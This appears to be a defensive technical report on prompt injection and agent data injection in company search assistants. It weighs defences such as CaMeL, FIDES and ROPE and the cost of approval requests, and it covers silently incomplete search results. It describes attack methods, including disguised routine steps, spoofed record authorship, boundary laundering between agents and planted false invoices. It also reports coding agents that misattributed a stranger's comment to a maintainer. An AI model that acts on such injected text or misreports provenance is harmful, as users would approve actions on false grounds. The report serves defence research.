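Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. The figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences in different ways. Against MELON, 95% of attacks succeeded when the attackers knew its design, and 76% succeeded when they did not.

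Many successful attacks contained nothing that looked like an attempt to override the user. Some presented the attacker's goal as a routine step that the agent had to complete first. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the model processes the step as part of that request. A detector that blocked all such text would also block many genuine workplace procedures.

These attackers had advantages that the outsider who writes to Priya's company may lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave them large amounts of computing power, and the automated attacks on detectors could use the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The outsider may never learn what the assistant did with the ticket. However, the contestants had only limited feedback and still, as a group, succeeded in every scenario tested. An attacker can also practise on a copy of a public model or detector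 before writing to the company.

### Current success rates and what they are worth

Newer models resist injected instructions much better, partly because developers now train them against automated attackers. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against an attacking agent called GPT-Red, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In internal tests based on GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has also retired two older tests because recent models do so well on them.

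The internal result may overstate Astra's resistance to attack, since the model's training used the same approach as the test. Better evidence comes from Gray Swan, an outside company that runs contests for attackers. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests in early 2026, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These contests took place before Astra's release in September, so an attacker who adapted to Astra might do better.

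Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the earlier Fable 5 from an adaptive test on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Because the test was adaptive, these low rates partly address Nasr and colleagues' criticism, but results for coding may not carry over to searching a company's documents.

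Such improvements make attacks harder, but they are not enough against an attacker who can make many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3.77% chance of success, which matches the older of OpenAI's two internal figures, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 18 attempts. At the newer rate of 0.21%, it would take about 330. Submitting that many support tickets would be difficult, especially if the company limits how many one person can send. But after 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one success would be about 88% (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰), and a large company may receive that many tickets in a day.

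Even a weak detector can help if somebody acts on its alerts. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 34.9% of the injected instructions. If it caught each attempt independently at that rate, the chance of it missing ten hostile tickets in a row would be about 1.4% (0.651¹⁰). This estimate is too optimistic for skilled attackers, who could reuse wording that had passed the detector. It is more realistic for the pranks and copied phrases that make up much of what Google found.

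Nasr and colleagues likewise consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but only as one part of a wider defence. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the possible harm. Priya's employer might accept one successful attack in 500 attempts if the result were an oddly worded summary, but not if it were a payment to a stranger. Microsoft designs its products assuming that some injections will get through, and uses permissions, blocked leak routes and user approval to limit the damage.

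### False facts without instructions

*SPA* points out that an attack can also succeed without giving the model any instruction, for example by supplying a false account number for a payment the user requested. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues identified a more deceptive version, which they call agent data injection. The attacker's text imitates information that the system normally provides, such as who wrote a message.

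A support ticket contains both kinds of information. The ticketing system records the sender's address, while the sender controls the body of the message. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, with ‖ meaning "joined to". Choi and colleagues' definitions then amount to:

instruction injection: model(I, T, U‖A) ≈ model(I‖A, T, U)

data injection: model(I, T, U‖A) ≈ model(I, T‖A, U)

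The left side is the same in both lines because the attacker can write only in the untrusted part. The ≈ means the model's output is almost the same for the two sides of a line. With instruction injection, the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. With data injection, it responds as if the system had recorded that text as a fact.

The attack works because tools send records to the model as text, with punctuation separating fields and records. If a message imitates that punctuation, the model may treat one record as two, and the second can carry any author's name. Ordinary programs use exact rules to find where a record ends, but models also accept imperfect imitations of the punctuation, so standard methods of neutralising it did not reliably stop the attack.

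Choi and colleagues showed that three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, treated a stranger's comment as if a project's maintainer had written it. The agents asked the user for approval before running the command it recommended, but they told the user that the maintainer had written the comment, so the user had little reason to refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

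Of 108 such attacks in a version of AgentDojo, 49.1% succeeded against GPT-5.2, which had resisted almost all of the injected instructions. Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, allowed 94 and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. These checks look for departures from the user's task, but in this attack the agent stays on the task and works from false information.

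The experiment used only one model for its agent tests and assumed that attackers knew how the tool formatted its records, which they can often learn from public code. Newer models may do better, but the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish measure resistance to injected instructions, so they do not show whether this is true.

One defence adds a random code to each field name so that an attacker cannot predict what a genuine record will look like. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the remaining successful attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, for example to total all transactions. Priya's question also requires a total. If the ticket contained what looked like a 41st invoice, for $50,000, the assistant could report $450,000 even though the ticket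 included no instructions. A program that added up the amounts directly from the finance server's records would not count the ticket.

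## Designs that keep retrieved text from authorising actions

No training method or detector makes a model ignore every hostile passage, so the tool layer has to limit what happens when a model follows one. It should let retrieved text change what an answer says, but not which tools run, whose permissions they use, or where data goes. A support ticket could then still mislead Priya about a disputed bill, but it could not make her assistant email her invoices to a stranger.

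This can hold even when the ticket fools a model, as long as that model either has no tools or has its calls checked by other software. Surapani and colleagues describe the check as a comparison of two records, one showing who gave the assistant its authority and the other showing where the content behind a proposed call came from. Priya's login may allow the assistant to send email, but if the reason for sending one came from an outsider's ticket, the tool layer can refuse the call based on the second record.

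### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives retrieved text. A quarantined model reads the retrieved text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a name, such as "email summary 1", without receiving its contents.

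Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. Every step would follow the plan, but the document would go to the attacker.

Their own design, CaMeL (2025), closes the gap by recording where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

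1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It has not read the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and records that it is a possible source of untrusted text.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
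4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

The interpreter's record is a provenance label, stored outside the model, that gives the source and trust level of a piece of data. The quarantined model cannot change this label, even if text in the email influences what the model writes.

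Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Retrieved text can still influence which branch of the plan runs. If Priya's program looks up a contract whenever a bill is in dispute, a false ticket can trigger the lookup, but it cannot add a step that sends email. The policies on individual calls are instead meant to keep corrupted values out of the steps that the plan allows.

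The division also helps protect privacy. The privileged model never receives the documents, so a company could use a hosted model for planning and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

### FIDES: labels and flow rules

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planning model chooses one tool call at a time. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data.

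When the system combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

integrity(x, y) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. The rule also covers text a model generates, which takes the combined label of everything in the model's input. This is often too cautious, because the model may have ignored most of that input, but there is no precise way to trace which parts it used.

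FIDES then applies two flow rules before it runs a call:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences runs only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. The operator can require the same of particular arguments, such as an email's recipient.
- **Permitted flow:** data may leave through a tool only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

The permitted-flow rule does not prevent injection by itself, so a hostile ticket could still cause an unwanted email, though only to people who may already read the email's contents. The trusted-action rule alone lets a user deliberately send information to someone who could not open the source document. For example, Priya could tell Tom when the company will pay him, though he has no access to the payment schedule. An operator who wants the strongest protection can require both rules, but then Priya could not send Tom the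 date.

With these labels, one untrusted ticket in an ordinary agent's conversation would make the whole context untrusted and block every consequential call after it. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables and gives the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool, or have a separate model without tools process the contents. It can also read the contents itself, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

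Some decisions depend on a small fact in an untrusted document, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model that reads the document to a yes or no answer. An attacker may still control that answer, but one bit cannot contain an instruction or an address, so an operator might reasonably let the planning model act on it.

### Priya's question, line by line

Suppose Priya asks her assistant to total last quarter's contractor costs, list any disputed bills, and email both to the finance director. The operator labels the invoice amounts as trusted because finance staff enter them, and the support tickets as untrusted because outsiders write them. For every email, the operator requires both the decision to send it and the recipient to be trusted. The body may include untrusted text, but the permitted-flow rule applies to the email's contents.

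With FIDES, the run could look like this:

| Line | Call | Integrity of the data | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for last quarter's invoices | Trusted | Priya, director |
| 2 | Add up the amounts | Trusted | Priya, director |
| 3 | Search tickets for disputed bills | Untrusted | Priya, director, support staff |
| 4 | Ask the separate model to list the disputes | Untrusted | Priya, director, support staff |
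| 5 | Email the total and the list to the director | Untrusted | Priya, director |

After line 3, FIDES stores the tickets in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, "#tickets". On line 4, the separate model reads the tickets and puts its list in "#disputes". The attacker may be able to use the hostile ticket to put anything in that list, but the separate model cannot call tools.

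On line 5, FIDES combines the labels of the total and the list. The combined label excludes the support staff as readers because they are not allowed to read the invoices. The email passes both rules because the decision to send it and the recipient came from Priya's request, and the director is allowed to read all the contents.

If the planning model opens "#tickets" and follows the attacker's instruction to email the invoices to an outside address, the call breaks the trusted-action rule because the model's context is now untrusted. It also breaks the permitted-flow rule because the recipient is not among the invoices' readers. The model can no longer email the director without approval either, so the attacker may have stopped the task but has not obtained any data.

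Even in the successful run, the director's email might falsely state that no bills are in dispute. The $400,000 total is safer, because ordinary code calculated it from the finance records.

Before a document enters the model's context, Bhatt and colleagues' rule checks whether the readers are allowed to see it. FIDES makes this check later, when a tool sends data out, so the assistant can use a private document for work that the recipient never receives. However, FIDES's usual rules do not check replies to the user, so they would miss the hidden figure in the draft that Alice sends to Bob herself.

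### Security results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without flow rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. When they turned off FIDES's rules but still hid untrusted text in variables, 21 attacks succeeded. The planning model could still open a variable and read the text, and nothing checked its tool calls afterwards.

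The rules prevented many legitimate tasks as well. These are the completion rates when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Variables recovered some of the lost tasks in every area except travel, where the rules already allowed most tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models cannot recover every task, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

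The security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator does not know in advance where attackers will write, and one field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attacker get past both the hidden variables and the trusted-action rule.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion depend heavily on the tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, and Luo and colleagues also found only a small loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, where a main agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.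 In *ROPE* (2026), Ma, Xiao and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans. They used older models, but a program written before the retrieved text is read suits such tasks poorly whichever model writes it.

CaMeL also needs more preparation. The privileged model has to write code to handle a search result before the result is available, so the tool's description must specify the result's exact format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these specifications to both of their benchmarks. They regard this as a modest, one-time task for each set of tools.

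According to Willison, CaMeL's creators acknowledge that people must write and maintain security policies, and he doubts that ordinary users can do this well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even the restricted Python that CaMeL uses has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run, and recommends a purpose-built language with limited loops and simple conditions.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs of this kind also use more tokens than probabilistic defences. CaMeL was many times slower than an undefended agent in Li and colleagues' timing test. Priya might accept that delay for a quarterly report, but probably not for a quick question.

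### When one agent passes text to another

Running CaMeL in every agent does not necessarily protect a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a main agent, an agent that queried a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. All three used CaMeL without additional policies on individual calls. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

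The first two agents kept to their plans. The main agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included emailing the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data can fail in this way.

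Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction sent through the first channel if it depends on a tool's output. Data travels through the second with its labels attached, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads it. To have a helper list the disputed bills, Priya's assistant would send the request through the instruction channel and the tickets through the data channel.

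In tests with 949 attack cases for each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering, and an attacker who targeted that weakness might succeed more often than 0.2% of the time. Multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer AssetOpsBench tasks than ordinary CaMeL, a much smaller drop than the one from adopting CaMeL in the first place.

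### Simpler patterns

An operator can get part of this protection without an interpreter or a full system of labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) introduces a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes several ways to do this. All of them sacrifice some generality by deliberately preventing an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

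In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. Priya's assistant could plan one invoice search, one ticket search and one email to the director. Text in the ticket might still change the email's wording, but it could not add another call.

In the stricter action-selector pattern, the model matches the user's request to an approved action, such as "show my unpaid invoices", and never receives the result. This works for a help desk with a few standard requests, but not for an assistant that has to read search results to write its answers.

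In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call processes each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers. For example, if each call reports only whether a support ticket disputes a bill, malicious instructions in one ticket can falsify that ticket's result but cannot affect how the system reads the others. The pattern is less useful when the answer depends on comparing two documents closely.

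Another approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) warns about a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this, even if the attack goes undetected.

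For a company search assistant, the outgoing channel is usually the easiest to remove, because the assistant exists to search private data and outsiders' text is spread throughout the collection. But the operator has to look for outgoing channels beyond the obvious tools. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address in the assistant's answer, and a web search sends its query to another company. The rule covers only leaks, so an assistant with no outgoing channel could still delete Priya's files if it had permission.

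### Agents that search from what they have just read

Open-ended research seems impossible if retrieved text must never influence the next call, because such research can't be planned in advance. For example, a ticket might mention an older contract, which refers to a price list that nobody knew about. An assistant that could not follow these references would miss the explanation for the disputed bill.

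Requests that let a document determine the action are also the ones that most need protection. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by how much they left to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard set of attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests of this kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more specific kinds. When they tested ten defences against adaptive attacks, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

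CaMeL can follow up on retrieved text only in ways its program already includes. For example, the program could extract a contract number from the ticket and pass it to a contract search. It cannot search for the price list unless the privileged model included that step in the program, so Priya would have to notice the reference to the list and ask again. The plan-then-execute pattern has the same limitation because it also fixes the plan in advance.

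FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can open the ticket and continue searching. If the operator treats internal searches as inconsequential, the context's untrusted label does not block them. After opening the ticket, the assistant can no longer take consequential actions without approval, but this makes little difference if Priya only wants an answer.

Combining private and public research is harder. Costa and colleagues point out that even a search of the public web can have effects that outsiders can observe. Once the assistant has read Priya's invoices, the label rule marks every query it writes as confidential, so the permitted-flow rule would block later web searches. The assistant could search the web first, or use a separate agent that never receives the invoices, but neither works well when the private documents determine what to look for.

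ROPE, the design that Ma, Xiao and colleagues propose, leaves the order of steps free. Before the agent starts, a model reads only trusted information, including the user's request, and sets a rule for each sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient. Most of these rules require the value to appear in one of three trusted places:

- the request itself or the user's account details
- content from a sender whom the user named and the platform has authenticated
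- protected fields in the user's own records, such as past payments

Ordinary code makes the comparison before each call that changes something or sends data out. Calls that only read always pass.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 46.7% to 36.7%, a much smaller loss than with other defences of similar strength. This result depends largely on the model that sets the rules, which was Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper models sometimes set rules that were too loose. When those models could only tighten the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 15.0% to 18.3% of the tasks.

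ROPE blocks actions whose key values appear only in untrusted text. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it could not distinguish the genuine number from one that an attacker had inserted. The supplier could solve this by signing the bill or offering an authenticated record, but the agent's operator cannot do either.

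The objection therefore applies much more strongly to CaMeL than to FIDES or ROPE. Free searching is still risky, since a ticket could lead the assistant to read the performance reviews of Priya's team. Limits on search arguments, such as those in ToolFence, would be needed to prevent this.

### Asking a person

All these designs sometimes block a call that the user wants, and the usual remedy is to ask the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should count these requests when they compare agents. Many commercial agents already request approval before they run code or change files, so a test that counts only completed tasks makes them look more independent than they are.

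Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured both on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, they obtained these results:

| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with flow rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

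Prudentia extends FIDES. It shows the planning model which rules apply and requires the model to justify opening a variable, so the model can often choose a route that needs no approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement marks the email as trusted and lets the agent do all ten without ten separate requests. But the endorsement also covers any hostile instruction in the email, so its safety depends on how carefully the user reads the text. A user who would notice a strange payment in a separate approval request may miss it in a long email.

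Frequent approval requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without looking. Experience offers only limited protection. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while tired from jet lag. Flow rules reduce the problem because people review only the calls that the rules cannot clear, but these are the hardest to judge.

The approval request must also be accurate. Choi and colleagues showed that agents could name the wrong author of a message when asking for approval. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval screens could show the provenance labels, which an attacker cannot alter. Priya would then see that a proposed payment came from an outsider's ticket, whatever author the ticket named. Kolluri and colleagues leave designing and testing such screens to future work.

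An approval should cover only the action and consequences that the user saw. If a traveller wants to use a non-refundable $500 certificate for a $348 fare, Wang and colleagues' system asks for explicit approval of the $152 loss, because agreeing to the flight does not imply agreeing to lose the money. If the fare changes before the booking goes through, the earlier approval no longer counts. The user also cannot approve anything that the airline's rules forbid.

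### False content in a permitted answer

None of these designs ensures that retrieved text is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that leads the separate model to write an empty summary. The agent then sends the summary to the right person with the right permissions, without breaking any rule. An operator could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside email.

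The attacks that still succeed against ROPE show the same limit. Across all the tests with a fixed attack, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23 of these, the agent's answer recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a fraudulent link, to a recipient whom the user had chosen. The other seven succeeded because the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could write. ROPE checks where an action is directed, but the first group involved no action and the second had a legitimate destination.

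Protecting the answer requires better control of what enters the collection, but researchers have studied this less. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. The main method in 42 of the attack papers was planting false or hostile content before retrieval, while only four of the defence papers concentrated on protecting the collection.

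Labels can still help the reader judge an answer. If the assistant's application shows which statements rest on untrusted documents, Priya can see that the $400,000 total comes from the finance records, while the claim that a bill is in dispute comes from a single ticket. She can check with the contractor before withholding a payment.

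## How partial search failures get hidden, and what a tool should report

An answer can be wrong even when every document behind it is genuine, if other relevant documents never reached the model. This can happen without an attack or a broken permission rule. When one of the four partitions times out, Priya's assistant correctly adds up the 30 invoices it receives and reports $300,000 instead of $400,000.

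This partial failure becomes a silent failure if nothing tells the model or Priya about the missing partition. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure as one where the tool call appears to succeed, the information it returns is not good enough for the task, and nobody adequately discloses the problem to the agent or the user. A tool layer can report the timeouts it detects, even though it cannot prevent them all.

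### Where results go missing

Incomplete or mistaken results have several causes, and most of them produce a response that looks normal. In these invented cases, every invoice is for $10,000:

| Cause | What happens in the search | What Priya may read |
|---|---|---|
| A partition times out | Ten invoices never arrive | Her contractors cost $300,000 |
| The tool returns only the first page | The search finds 40 invoices and returns ten | They cost $100,000 |
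| The index is out of date | Two invoices arrived after the last update | They cost $380,000 |
| One of several sources is down | The ticket system does not respond | No bills are in dispute |
| The search service ignores the date filter | Four quarters of invoices arrive | They cost $1.6 million |
| Code turns an error into an empty list | No invoices arrive | They cost nothing |

Some cut-offs are unavoidable, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Singh and colleagues found single tool responses nearly as large as their agent's limit. Vector search has a less obvious cut-off, because a search for the ten closest chunks normally returns ten, whether the collection holds 40 relevant invoices or none. To calculate a total, the tool needs to select invoices by exact conditions, such as document type and date range.

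Ignored filters are hard to notice. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four similar requests to one vendor's API, the interface through which other programs use its service. The requests filtered by job seniority and number of employees:

| Seniority | Employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

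The vendor's format uses "vp" for the job title and a comma in the range. Spelling out the job title returned no results. Writing the range with a hyphen returned the same number of results as omitting the range, which suggests that the service ignored it. All four responses had a success status code and no error field.

A tool could detect some of these faults by comparing counts. Adding a condition cannot increase the number of matches, and if the number stays the same, the service may have ignored the condition. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which measured silent failures in 15 real APIs, presents a system that checks every tool result and rechecks any that fail. Comparisons that need a second search add time and cost, so an operator might reserve them for totals and other answers that depend on completeness.

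### Partial results in Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch divides an index into partitions called shards and can keep several copies of each. One server sends the query to a copy of every relevant shard and combines the results. If a copy does not respond, the server tries another. If no copy of a shard responds, Elasticsearch by default returns the results from the other shards. According to *Reading and Writing documents*, a guide from Elasticsearch's developer, Elastic, this partial response has the same status code as a complete one, 200 OK.

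The evidence of a failure is in the body of the response. Elastic's *Search API* describes a field called "timed_out" and a group of shard counts. If one of the four partitions in Priya's search failed, the response would include these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Total shards | 4 |
| Successful shards | 3 |
| Failed shards | 1 |
| Matching documents | 30 |
| Is the number of matches exact? | Yes ("eq") |

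The last value is misleading because the count is exact only for the shards that responded. The discussion thread *How to recreate shard failure* contains a real response in which one of two shards had failed but Elasticsearch still marked the total of 26 as exact.

Timeouts can be reported differently from other failures. Elastic's *The _search API* explains that when a caller sets a time limit, each shard stops at the limit and returns only the matches it has collected so far. Elasticsearch may still count that shard as successful. In another thread, *Elasticsearch inaccurate shard state when timed_out is true*, a user posted a response that had timed out although all 40 shards were "successful". The user knew the match count was too low because a separate database held the same records. By contrast, OpenSearch's *Error Log* (2025) gives an example of a timed-out search with one failed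 shard out of ten.

A tool therefore has to check several fields:

complete = no timeout ∧ no early stop ∧ successful shards = total shards ∧ results returned = exact number of matches

Checking only for failed shards would miss any shard that Elasticsearch has not yet assigned to a server, because such a shard counts as neither successful nor failed. The last condition detects when a page limit has left out results. A search returns ten results unless the caller asks for more, and by default it counts matches exactly only up to 10,000. Above that, the total is a lower bound.

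Operators can set "allow_partial_search_results" to false to make Elasticsearch return an error instead of a partial result, but searches then fail more often. If each shard were independently available 99% of the time, a search of four shards would be complete about 96% of the time (0.99⁴), but a search of 40 shards only about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). Spare copies of the shards reduce the risk, but it still grows with the number of shards.

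Elastic also made partial results the default in ES|QL, its newer query language, citing resilience. Before version 8.19, any error made the whole query fail. Programs that relied on this now have to check the "is_partial" field, and Elastic warns that those that don't may make incorrect assumptions about the response.

The right setting depends on the question. According to a reply in *Elasticsearch inaccurate shard state when timed_out is true*, an online shop usually prefers to show some products, while someone adding up financial figures cannot accept a total with an unknown error. Priya's question is of the second kind. Scaling up the total from three partitions to estimate all four would give her the right answer only because the example spreads the invoices evenly. A missing partition might hold no invoices or the most expensive ones. The user who started the thread had tried the stricter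 setting and found the responses too slow, so a tool might use it only for totals.

### How the warning gets lost

Elasticsearch puts the warning in its response, but the model receives it only if the software in between passes it on. Hibernate Search, a library that connects Java programs to search engines, used to discard it. *Errors returned by OpenSearch/ElasticSearch not handled correctly* (Lanz, 2023) describes a query that returned no results and no error. One of the two shards had rejected the query as too complex, and the library had returned an empty list. Lanz could not find any code that read the shard counts, and Rodière, a maintainer, confirmed that there was none. Hibernate Search later added a setting that controls whether it ignores such failures.

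The same mistake can cause a permanent gap when a program copies documents from one system to another. Camunda's *Unassigned Indices/Shards might cause data loss during import* describes a program that copied numbered events out of Elasticsearch in batches. It had reached event 150 when Elasticsearch restarted. The index that held events 100 to 199 was not ready yet, so the next search returned events from 200 onwards. The program treated these as the next batch and never imported the events it had skipped. Camunda has since fixed the bug. If a company filled its document index this way, every later search could run without errors and still miss the skipped documents.

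The software that connects a search engine to a model can also drop the warning. Glama's *Elasticsearch MCP Server* reproduces early code for Elastic's own MCP server. Its search tool returned the documents, the total number of results and the number shown, but left out the shard counts, the timeout field and whether the total was exact. Priya's assistant would have received "Total results: 30, showing 30 from position 0", which seems to confirm that nothing is missing. Later versions may report more.

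According to OpenSearch, a timed-out search appears in the query response but not in the search engine's logs. If the tool discards that warning, the operator may have no other record of it. The tool layer should therefore log the shard counts and the timeout field.

### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. Each tool reaches a biological database through a wrapper, which is code that presents the database's API in a form the model can use. An AI agent compared the documentation of the databases, APIs and wrappers to find possible failures. The researchers then ran test queries through a second agent and had the first agent judge the results. For 15 of the databases, two of them also checked the judgements by hand and repeated the calls.

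The researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. The API caused 52 of them and the wrapper 25. Another 11 came from the databases themselves or from the agent's interpretation, and the researchers could not determine the origin of the remaining three. Missing data or fields were the most common problem (38 instances), followed by problems with search, filtering and ranking (20).

Many of these failures occurred in software that was working as built. The search tool for EMDB, a database of electron microscope data, returned at most 1,000 of more than 61,000 entries. The ClinVar wrapper left out the field showing which submissions contribute to a genetic variant's overall classification. For some clinical trials, the website states that no results have been posted, but the tool returned a success message and an empty field. An agent could not tell whether the results did not exist or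 the tool had failed to find them.

The audit does not show how often silent failures happen. The 91 failures make up 46% of the test cases, but the researchers tested cases where they already suspected a fault. They also describe the choice of the 15 databases both as random and as based on documented signs of failure. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportions as typical.

The method also contributes to the high share of API and wrapper failures, since comparing documentation reveals missing features but few of an agent's mistakes. The examples are still useful to Priya's employer because a better model cannot recover a field that the wrapper has removed.

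### What MCP's error flag can express

MCP reports errors in two ways. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist, or that the server had an internal fault. A tool execution error means that the tool could not do what the call asked, and it arrives as an ordinary result with the flag "isError" set to true. Applications should pass execution errors to the model, but they may withhold protocol errors.

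A model's ability to correct an invalid input depends partly on whether the server reports it as a protocol error or an execution error. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. If the server reported the rejection as a protocol error, the model did not learn the reason and could send the same date again. The proposal describes the coding assistant Cursor repeating one such request three times. MCP now treats invalid inputs as execution errors.

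Neither value of the error flag accurately describes a partial failure. If it is false, Priya's 30 invoices look like the full set, and if it is true, they look unusable. The "resultType" field is also easy to misread, because its value is "complete" when the call has finished and needs no more input, even if the tool failed. In the Model Context Protocol specification's example of a rejected date, "resultType" is "complete" and the error flag is true.

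A tool can report more by returning structured content, which is data in named fields. If its developer publishes a schema for these fields, the server's results must follow it. MCP defines no fields for completeness, so each developer has to choose them, and two search tools may describe the same timeout differently.

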